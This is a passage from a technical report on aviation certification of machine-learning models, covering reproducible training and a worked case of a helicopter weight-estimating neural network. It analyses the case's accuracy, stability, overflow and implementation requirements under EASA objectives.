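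A good result under LM-08 is not evidence of reproducibility on either reading. The applicant should agree on a reading with EASA, define the error exactly and report the two numbers. The applicant should also report the variance of predictions between runs, measured on validation data, under a different name and with its own limit. LM-02 requires the applicant to set acceptable levels for bias and variance at the planning stage, so both limits should be in the plan before training starts.

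### How many runs to pay for

As in the retraining test for stability, 29 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all runs would be acceptable. Raising that share to 99% requires 299 such runs, since 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just below 0.05. The table gives other values, assuming that one run takes a day.

| Runs, all acceptable | Share of acceptable runs shown with 95% confidence | Time on one machine | Chance of passing if 99% of runs are acceptable |
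| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | At least 55% | 5 days | 95% |
| 10 | At least 74% | 10 days | 90% |
| 29 | At least 90% | 1 month | 75% |
| 59 | At least 95% | 2 months | 55% |
| 299 | At least 99% | 10 months | 5% |

For a network that takes two weeks to train, 29 runs occupy one machine for 13 months and 299 runs occupy it for more than 11 years. Using more machines reduces the waiting time but not the total computing time.

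Doing 299 training runs will seldom be worthwhile. Only one model flies, and the applicant tests it separately, so the share of acceptable runs does not measure the failure rate of the aircraft's detector. Showing that at least 90% of runs are acceptable is enough to rule out a procedure that works only by luck.

Many developers start from a network that someone else has already trained, so repeated runs take much less computation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft that starts from weights trained on two public image collections. Thirty runs from those weights would show how much the last stage of training varies, but not the effect of different starting weights. The requirement should therefore identify the file of starting weights by its checksum.

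Evidence that training is reproducible must include every run. Suppose a training procedure produces an acceptable detector only 10% of the time. A team that trains 29 detectors has a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable one. If the team reports only the best run, the assessor has no sign that nine runs in ten fail. Reporting all 29 runs would make the high failure rate clear.

The applicant should therefore draw the seeds at random and record them before training. If a power cut stops a run, the team can repeat it with the same seed, but a run that fails to learn counts as a failure. The applicant must also fix the rule for ending a run. Durand and colleagues kept the version of their detector from around step 50,000 of a possible 90,000, where its loss on the validation data was lowest. A program can apply that rule in every run, so the results do not depend on how an engineer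 reads the curves.

### Repeating a run exactly

For every training session, Durand and colleagues run their deep-learning library in deterministic mode and save a snapshot of the code, the software it depends on and the hardware configuration. They also list what to keep so that others can repeat an experiment. The following procedure combines their list with the controls from the previous section:

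1. Calculate checksums for the images, the labels and the lists that divide them into training and validation data. Keep the scripts that cleaned and converted the data, since EASA wants every data operation to be reproducible.
2. Store the complete software environment, with exact versions of the libraries and drivers, and record the type of processor.
3. Store the initial weights.
4. Set and record every seed, including those of the separate processes that load and augment the data.
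5. Switch on deterministic routines and switch off the automatic choice of routine. Make the program stop if it reaches an operation that has no deterministic version.
6. Log the examples in every batch and the random changes made to them.
7. Save the state of training at regular intervals, with its checksum. The state includes the weights, the random number generators and anything the training algorithm carries from one step to the next, such as momentum.
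8. Have people who did not train the model repeat the run from the archive alone, and compare the checksums.

The last step reveals omissions that the developers cannot see, such as an unlisted library that is installed on their own machine. The intermediate checksums help to locate the cause. If the two runs match at step 41,000 but not at step 42,000, the engineers need to examine only those thousand steps.

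An assessor can check part of a training run by repeating it from a saved state. If a run has 90,000 steps and a state is saved every thousand, repeating one of the 90 segments takes about 1% of the computation of the full run. Checking ten segments chosen at random is likely to detect widespread departures from the declared procedure, but will probably miss an isolated one. If 18 segments do not match the procedure, the sample has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only one segment does not match, the chance is 11%.

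Repeating the training exactly also repeats any mistakes in it. If a script swaps the labels "vehicle" and "person" for one airport, the independent team will run the same script and get the same checksum.

### Checking a run on different hardware

An assessor may not have the same type of GPU as the applicant, and the applicant may no longer have it ten years later. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, change the arithmetic so that different types of GPU can produce the same results. The trainer calculates in higher precision than the result needs and rounds after the intermediate steps. If one GPU gets 0.123421 and another 0.123423, both round to 0.1234. Values close to a rounding boundary can still differ after rounding, as when 0.123449 becomes 0.1234 and 0.123451 becomes 0.1235. For these, the trainer records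 the direction of rounding, and the auditor's computer rounds the same way.

This method exactly reproduced the training of a 50-layer ResNet and a small language model on three types of Nvidia GPU. It allows an applicant to make the second claim, but only if they used it in the original training run. Its higher precision also slows training.

Without special arithmetic, an assessor can still check short stretches of a run approximately. If the difference between two runs grows by 6.5% per step, as in the previous section's illustration, it less than doubles in ten steps. If the developer saves two states ten steps apart, the assessor can rerun those steps from the first state on any suitable computer and check that the result is very close to the second. The tolerance has to be based on measurements on the developer's and the assessor's types of computer.

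### Whether certification needs any of this

Durand and colleagues argue that, for certification, the applicant needs to keep only what is required to build the model (its architecture, settings and weights) and the certification data set, which a separate team keeps away from the developers. With these, an assessor can build the model and verify that it meets the requirements, much as for hardware. Durand and colleagues consider keeping records of the training data and the training run good internal practice, but say these records may be less critical for certification. The same company's earlier *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) included the training process among the things to track.

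The case against requiring reproducible training is stronger than the comparison with hardware suggests. A factory builds each altimeter separately, so engineers can learn little about one from testing another unless production is consistent. Weight files don't have this problem because they can be copied exactly. Training happens once, like design, and authorities don't require engineers to repeat a wing's design.

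Whether training needs to be reproducible depends largely on whether it is more like writing a program or compiling one. Under DO-178C, the developer should keep what is needed to regenerate the executable program from its source, but two programmers need not write the same code. If the weights are the source, storing them is enough. If they are the output of a process whose source is the data and the training script, the developer should be able to regenerate them. Valot and colleagues treat their weights as a data file separate from the program, which fits better with viewing the weights as source.

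A reproducible run can, however, support one of the two things Durand and colleagues want to keep, the evidence from the certification data. These data are good evidence only if nobody used them in training, which Durand and colleagues ask the applicant to confirm. If an independent team regenerates the same weights from an archive that contains none of the certification images, that run cannot have used them in training. But the rerun cannot show whether someone looked at the test results while choosing the settings. Controlling access to the data, which Durand and colleagues also propose, protects better against that.

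Evidence about the training process also affects how much we can conclude from a passed test. In the test that allows up to two misses in 838 encounters, a detector with a 0.1% miss rate passes 95% of the time and one with a 1% miss rate passes 1% of the time. Suppose a training procedure produces only these two kinds of detector.

| Share of runs that give the good detector | Share of passed detectors that are poor |
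| --- | --- |
| 95% | About 1 in 1,800 |
| 10% | Nearly 9% |

The test is the same in both rows, but a pass gives the assessor much more reason for confidence in the first row. This supports the fourth claim, since identical checksums would not show which row applies. The argument's weakness is that more testing can often achieve the same result. With 917 encounters and no misses allowed, the 9% falls to about 0.2%, though the good detector then passes only 40% of the time. Retraining may be the easier way to gather evidence where each encounter requires a flight and a training run takes a day of computing, but it may not be for a small camera system with plenty of recordings.

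Training should also be reproducible so that engineers can investigate faults. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that being able to trace how each version of a model was produced helps engineers and auditors find the root causes of anomalies. Engineers can reproduce a fault with only the frozen model. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* that every numerical operation of a machine-learning system can in principle be repeated and analysed. But to find out why the model learned the fault, engineers need the training data and probably some retraining.

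Exact repetition is also less useful than it seems for investigating a failure. Suppose the detector misses a fuel truck, and the engineers suspect a batch of wrong labels. They correct the labels, retrain with the old seed, and the new detector finds the truck. The correction may have helped, but any small change in the data would have produced a somewhat different detector, which might also have found the truck. The engineers can get better evidence by training 20 detectors with different seeds on each version of the labels. If 12 miss the truck with the old labels and only one misses it with the corrected labels, the wrong labels are very probably a cause. An investigation therefore needs an archive from which the team can train many models, and a fixed seed is mainly useful for confirming that the archive is complete.

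Retraining after certification is probably the best practical reason for making training reproducible. Cameras change and errors turn up in the data, so most applicants will eventually need a new model. If they can no longer run the old procedure, they cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the new data or from a new version of a library. An applicant who has kept only the old weights could start again with a new procedure. That is slower and more expensive, but the new model will need its own tests either way, and if those are good enough, starting again is not unsafe.

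The tests are the weak point in the argument for relying on the frozen model alone. The runway detector of Durand and colleagues must fail no more than once in 10,000 approaches. Showing this directly with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 independent approaches without a failure, but their certification set has only 3,488 images from nine flights. They therefore estimate the failure rate mainly from simulated approaches. Simulated images also make up about 15% of their development data. If the same software produced both, the detector could have learned features that appear only in simulated images, and the simulated tests would not reveal it. To recognise this risk, an assessor needs to know what was in the training data. This justifies keeping records of the training, though not necessarily being able to repeat it.

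EASA's position lies between the two. Under LM-03, the applicant documents what credit it seeks from the training environment and qualifies the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the preferred approach as relying on it as little as possible. An applicant who wants to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model should qualify the tools. The fourth claim is similar, so an applicant who uses it to reduce the testing of later models should expect to be asked about tool qualification. The evidence is easier to defend if it only supplements full tests of each model.

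An applicant to EASA cannot simply leave out LM-07, because EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition linked to the rules for small aeroplanes, requires compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. The FAA settles such questions project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace gave the FAA test results and a description of the training data, procedure, tools and parameter choices for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The FAA approved a means of compliance for that network, whose failure would have only minor consequences.

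## A worked case: estimating a helicopter's weight

A helicopter has no sensor that measures its weight, so crews add up the weights of the aircraft, the people, the fuel and the cargo, using pessimistic assumptions. Airbus Helicopters has trained a network on data from its fleet to estimate the weight during take-off instead. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and predictions of how much life mechanical parts have left.

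Valot and colleagues, from the company and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, wrote requirements for this network, built it for two avionics processors and tested the result. They follow EASA's concept paper and the draft ED-324, and assume that the safety assessment assigns the network level C.

The network takes 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart, which makes 350 inputs. A program first scales each input to between 0 and 1. The output is also between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for the operational empty weight (the equipped aircraft with its crew, but no usable fuel or payload) and 1 for the maximum take-off weight.

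If these two weights are, for example, 4,000 kg and 6,000 kg, an output change of 0.001 corresponds to 2 kg.

| Requirement | Limit | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | Below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Explained variance | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| 99% interval for each of these two measures | Within 5% of the measured value | Error below 2%, explained variance above 82.8% |
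| Stability: change in output when the inputs rise by the smallest representable step | Below 0.001, for every input | Met with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 16-bit integers |
| Robustness: values inside the network | Within the specified range of each layer, for every input | Met, by proof |
| Replication: outputs of the trained and deployed models | Identical | Met in eight of nine configurations |

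### Average error and explained variance

The average error is the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true weights. For the example helicopter, the measured error of 1.9% is 114 kg, and the limit is 180 kg.

Explained variance, written *R*², compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant estimate equal to the average weight:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ȳ*)²

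Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is a true weight, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> the model's estimate and *ȳ* the average true weight. A model that ignores its inputs would fail this requirement. If every take-off weight were between 5,000 and 5,300 kg, a constant estimate of 5,150 kg would have an average error of at most 2.5% and meet the first limit, but its explained variance would be about zero. The network's explained variance of 84.9% means that its root-mean-square error is 39% of the standard deviation of the true weights.

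Neither figure limits the error on a single take-off. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, tested an earlier weight model on 4,288 samples and found an average error of 0.053 and a largest error of 0.55. If these errors are fractions of the range from empty to maximum weight, the largest would be 1,100 kg for the example helicopter. The limit for the largest error was 1.0, which on that scale would allow the model to estimate that a helicopter at maximum weight was empty.

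The average error also counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although underestimates are probably more dangerous. A heavy helicopter climbs less well, so a terrain warning based on too low a weight could come too late. The network's last layer cuts off any output above 1, so the system can never report that the helicopter is overloaded. An assessor should also require, for instance, that the model underestimates the weight by more than 300 kg on at most 1% of take-offs. These figures are only examples, and the actual ones would have to come from the safety assessment. Valot and colleagues do not derive their 3% from one either.

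The aircraft has no weight sensor, so the assessor should also ask where the true weights come from. If they come from the crews' calculations, the 1.9% includes the errors in those calculations, and a network that had learned to repeat a habitual overestimate would look accurate.

### A confidence interval from the test data

The 1.9% is an average over 2,110 test samples, and another 2,110 would give a slightly different figure. Valot and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which here resamples the test errors and needs no retraining. In its simplest form it works as follows:

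1. Draw 2,110 errors at random from the 2,110 measured ones, putting each back before drawing the next.
2. Calculate the average of the errors drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Discard the 50 lowest and the 50 highest. The rest span an approximate 99% interval.

For example, the errors 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 average 2, but one resample might be 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4, which average 2.6. The averages of the resamples vary roughly as much as the averages of real test sets would. The method assumes that the errors are independent, but not that they follow a normal distribution. It cannot account for conditions that are absent from the test data. For explained variance, the engineer has to resample whole test cases, because the formula uses the true weights as well as the errors.

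The requirement is that the true value lies within 5% of the measured one with a probability of at least 99%. For an average error of 1.9%, the upper limit should therefore be at most 1.995%. Valot and colleagues instead apply the 5% to the performance limits, which gives fixed thresholds of 3.15% for the error and 76% for the explained variance. Their bootstrap limits of 2% and 82.8% are well within these thresholds. Under the requirement as written, the explained variance passes on the lower side, because 82.8% is above the limit of 80.7%. The result for the error is unclear, because the reported "below 2%" is rounded and the figure may not be below 1.995%.

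The fixed thresholds are also too loose, because a model with a true error of 3.1% could pass. It would be simpler to require that the upper limit for the error is below 3% and the lower limit for the explained variance is above 80%. The reported results meet both conditions, so they support a more useful claim than either version of the requirement.

### Whether 2,110 samples are enough

As a second check, Valot and colleagues calculate how many samples the 5% interval needs. The average of *n* independent errors has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. For 99% confidence, 2.576 standard errors must fit into 5% of the average error:

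*n* > (2.576 · σ / (0.05 · average error))²

They report a σ of 0.05 and a minimum of 1,811 samples. But the formula gives about 18,400 samples for an average error of 0.019, nearly nine times as many as they have.

The two figures are probably on different scales. An average error of about 0.06 would give the published minimum. In the example, 114 kg is 0.019 of the maximum take-off weight but 0.057 of the 2,000 kg difference between empty and maximum weight, and σ may also be on this second scale.

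The bootstrap result supports this reading. If σ were 5% of the maximum take-off weight, the upper limit with 2,110 samples would be about 2.2%, but the reported limit is below 2%. On the second scale, the calculated limit is about 1.99%. The earlier weight model's figures also imply a σ of about 0.047, with an average error of 0.053. Valot and colleagues do not state the scale, but an applicant should, so that an assessor does not have to work it out.

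Even 2,110 samples may be too few for the 5% interval if they are not independent. Suppose they came from 211 helicopters with ten take-offs each, and the errors for one helicopter had a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for video frames, they would count as about 750 independent samples. The interval would widen to nearly 8% on either side, which would violate the 5% requirement. The upper limit for the error would be about 2.05%, still far below 3%, so the wider interval matters little for the claim that the assessor needs. The engineer can allow for such a correlation by resampling whole helicopters instead of single take-offs.

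### Stability under rounding

Valot and colleagues define stability in terms of rounding errors. If *x* stands for the 350 scaled inputs and ε for the smallest step of the number format, their requirement is

|weight(*x* + ε) − weight(*x*)| < 0.001 for every *x* in [0, 1]<sup>350</sup>

A computer rounds after almost every operation, and a badly arranged calculation can magnify the resulting errors. For example, subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave a result that is mostly rounding error. The limit of 0.001, or 2 kg in the helicopter example, keeps this effect small compared with the average error of 114 kg.

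This is much narrower than the stability EASA asks for under IMP-09, which concerns fluctuations such as sensor noise. For 32-bit numbers just below 1, ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. On a speed sensor with a range of 90 metres per second, that is about 5 micrometres per second. Real noise might be half a metre per second. A network could meet the limit even if its output changed nearly 17,000 times as fast as its inputs. The applicant therefore needs a separate requirement for sensor noise.

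The formula also raises all 350 inputs together. If an output depended only on the difference between two inputs, raising both equally would not change it, however sensitive it was to either alone. Rounding moves some inputs up and others down, so the requirement should cover every combination of changes up to ε.

Another weakness is that the requirement covers every input, but Valot and colleagues test it on samples and calculate a 99% bootstrap limit. They use training data, test data and Latin hypercube samples, which are spread evenly over the range of each input variable. The Latin hypercube samples are useful because they include combinations that no flight has produced. But a bootstrap only reuses measured values, so it gives no information about larger changes at untested inputs.

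If none of the 2,110 test samples exceeded the limit, the applicant could claim with 99% confidence that at least 99.78% of similar inputs stay within it. The requirement should then be rewritten in that statistical form. Otherwise the applicant has to prove a bound for all inputs, which may be difficult because the network multiplies quantities that all depend on the inputs.

### Robustness as the absence of overflow

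The robustness requirement also applies to the model's arithmetic. A signed 16-bit integer cannot exceed 32,767, so a larger intermediate result would overflow and could become a completely different number. The applicant must show that this never happens for inputs within the specified ranges.

The original network made this hard to show. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and updates a memory *c*:

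*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*<sub>*t*</sub> · *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *i*<sub>*t*</sub> · *c̃*<sub>*t*</sub>

At each step, *f*<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much of the old memory to keep and *i*<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much of the new candidate value *c̃*<sub>*t*</sub> to add. The original design used ReLU, which has no upper limit, to calculate the candidate value. A value that doubled at each of 25 steps would become more than 33 million times as large.

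Valot and colleagues replaced the original functions with clamps, which return 0 for anything below 0 and 1 for anything above 1. The factors and the candidate value then never exceed 1, so the memory can grow by at most 1 per step. Because it starts each estimate at zero, it never exceeds 25. They used interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges described under robustness, to show that all intermediate values fit the number formats.

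The requirement applies to every input in the ranges, and the proof covers all of them. But the proof does not address adverse conditions, which EASA expects the applicant to test under LM-13 and, for the deployed model, IMP-10. The network could meet the requirement and still be wrong by a tonne in strong gusts or with a frozen speed sensor.

The system marks its output as invalid when an input is outside the ODD. A second detector looks for unusual combinations of inputs, but it uses unsupervised learning, which the draft ED-324 does not cover. A suitable added requirement would be that, with any one sensor frozen, the system either keeps the average error below a stated limit or marks the output as invalid. The applicant would also have to limit how often the output may be invalid.

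### Retraining without changing the software

Valot and colleagues store the network's parameters in a separate file. Under DO-178C, such a file is a parameter data item, meaning data that influence what a program does without changing its executable code. New parameters therefore require a new file but no change to the program.

This works only if the program is safe with every file it might receive. Most of the network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. The size of such a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, for example, it cannot exceed 1.6. Valot and colleagues therefore cap the norm of each set of weights, a measure of its overall size, at its value before training. They check that the weights in the finished file are within the cap, and require the arithmetic to be free of overflow and numerically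 stable for any weights that meet this limit.

They justify this cap by saying that weights usually stay close to their starting values during training and tend to shrink under regularisation. This will not be true of every network, but the assessor does not have to rely on it, because anyone can check a finished file against the cap. If a retrained network exceeds it, the applicant has to constrain the training or verify the software for a larger range. The cap does not cover the biases, which the network adds to its weighted sums. These need limits too, which could go in the document that specifies the file's format and parameter ranges.

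A file within the cap may still contain a very inaccurate model. After retraining the model, the applicant can reuse the evidence about the program but has to repeat the tests of accuracy and stability.

The separate file also restores part of the traceability from requirements to code. Valot and colleagues use the requirements for the ML constituent directly as high-level requirements for the software. Their software low-level requirements specify how to carry out each operation and which parameter values to use, with a checksum that the aircraft's computer verifies at start-up. A qualified tool generates the code from a formal model of the operations, so the applicant need not test that code against the software low-level requirements. An assessor can trace every line of code to an operation, but can still trace the parameter values only to the training.

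### Preserving the model's properties

Under objective IMP-06, EASA asks the applicant to verify that implementation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties". The applicant first lists the properties to preserve, then compares the model before and after implementation, within the tolerances set under IMP-01.

In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues turn this into a method they call semantics preservation. The deployed model preserves the trained model's meaning if it still meets every limit the trained model met. Suppose the limit for the average error is 0.07 and the trained model's average error is 0.053. If no output of the deployed model differs from the trained model's output by more than 0.017, the average error cannot rise above 0.07. The engineer works out such a margin for every metric and uses the smallest as the replication criterion. Comparing the two models'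 outputs doesn't require the true weights, so a software team can do it without knowing the metrics.

For the earlier weight model, explained variance gave the smallest margin, 0.008. The 32-bit version on an avionics processor differed from the trained model by at most 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and a 16-bit integer version by 0.0004. Versions using integers of 12 bits or fewer, or the coarse BF16 format, differed by more than the margin.

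But the formula used to calculate the 0.008 margin makes it too large. Suppose a model's errors on two cases are +0.1 and −0.1, so its average signed error, or bias, is zero. If conversion changes them to +0.11 and −0.11, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021. The published formula gives an increase of 0.0001, because it multiplies the conversion difference by the bias instead of the average absolute error. Correcting this reduces the margin to about 0.003. The largest difference for the 16-bit floating-point version was also 0.003, which is too close to the margin to tell whether it is within it.

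How closely two models agree depends on how much of the calculation the model's description fixes. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still change the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens on overflow | The order of operations, and approximations of functions such as exponentials |
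| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the approximations | Wider registers or special instructions in the processor |
| SL3 | The hardware and rounding used for each operation | Nothing |

ONNX, the open file format used to describe the model, provides roughly the first level. It records number formats but does not define what happens when a result is out of range.

### Identical outputs in eight configurations out of nine

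For the 2026 model, Valot and colleagues chose the strictest replication criterion, identical outputs. This spares them from calculating a margin for every metric. They compared the two models on every input in the test set:

| Processor | Compiler | Number format | Identical outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, two optimisation settings | 16-bit integer | Yes, with both |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, two optimisation settings | 32-bit floating point | Yes, with both |
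| NXP T1042 | Diab | 16-bit integer | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | Diab | 32-bit floating point | No |
| NXP T1042 | Diab, strict arithmetic | 32-bit floating point | Yes |
| Texas Instruments TMS570 | Texas Instruments | 16-bit integer | Yes |
| Texas Instruments TMS570 | Texas Instruments | 32-bit floating point, in pairs | Yes |

The failure came from an instruction called fused multiply-add. A processor normally calculates *x* × *y* + *z* in two steps and rounds after each. The fused instruction rounds only once, at the end. For example, the product of 1.23 and 4.56 is 5.6088, which normally rounds to 5.61 at three significant digits, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gives 0.0088. The compiler's strict setting disables this instruction, and the outputs then match.

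The fused result is more accurate, so the rejected version may estimate the weight just as well. Valot and colleagues do not report how much its outputs differed. A difference of 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, as in the 2025 test, would be 1.4 grams for the example helicopter. A replication criterion with a tolerance would have allowed a difference that small.

The deployed model and the trained model give identical outputs on the whole test set, so their average error and explained variance on it are also the same. Valot and colleagues can therefore use the trained model's results for the deployed one.

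The 2,110 matches show with 99% confidence only that at least 99.78% of similar inputs would also match. Valot and colleagues warned in 2025 that the test set may not be sufficient, or even appropriate, for verifying an implementation. To claim that the two programs match on every input, the applicant must show that both perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding. This is easiest for integers, because adding them gives the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows, and the robustness proof already excludes overflow. The applicant still has to show that both programs scale and round the integers in the same way.

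An assessor should also ask which trained model the comparison used. The model description contains the original functions, which the clamps replace only later. For an input of 0, the original gate function returns 0.5 and the clamp returns 0, so the two networks will not necessarily give the same outputs. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the change may reduce accuracy and suggest further training if it does. EASA expects the applicant to feed any optimisation that affects behaviour back into the verification of the trained model, so the 1.9% needs to come from the network with clamps.

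In 2025, the outputs of a 16-bit version of the earlier model differed from those of the 32-bit trained model by up to 0.0004. In 2026, the 16-bit outputs were identical to the reference's, which suggests that the reference was itself a 16-bit version. If so, the applicant also has to compare the reference with the trained model.

### A requirement for reproducible training

Valot and colleagues set no requirement for reproducible training, since their paper is mainly about implementation. But they designed the software so that a retrained model needs only a new parameter file, which makes the reliability of the training procedure more important. EASA also expects applicants to address LM-07 again if they change the development environment, for example by moving to a newer version of the learning framework.

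The following requirement would fill the gap:

> An independent team shall obtain exactly the submitted parameter file when it repeats the archived training procedure, including any fine-tuning, with the recorded seed and on the recorded type of computer. A model trained by the same procedure on the same data with a new seed shall have an average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight and an explained variance above 80%, each with 99% confidence. It shall also meet the stability requirement and the recorded cap on the weights. At least 90% of such runs shall meet all these limits, with 95% confidence.

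As with the obstacle detector, the first part takes one extra training run and the second takes 29. The network has to run in under a millisecond on avionics processors, one of them only 300 MHz, so it must be small. Training it 30 times should therefore be practical.

The cap has to be a recorded number. If each run used its own starting weights as the cap, the cap would change with the seed, and a model could pass with weights outside the range for which the applicant verified the software.

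The applicant could also limit the difference between the old and new models' estimates. If the submitted model's average error is below 2% and a retrained model differs from it by at most 1% on average, the retrained model's error must be below 3% on the same take-offs. But a limit of 1% may be too strict. If two models each had an average error of 1.9% and their errors were normally distributed and unrelated, they would differ by about 2.7% on average. The applicant should therefore train a few models and measure how much they differ before setting a limit.
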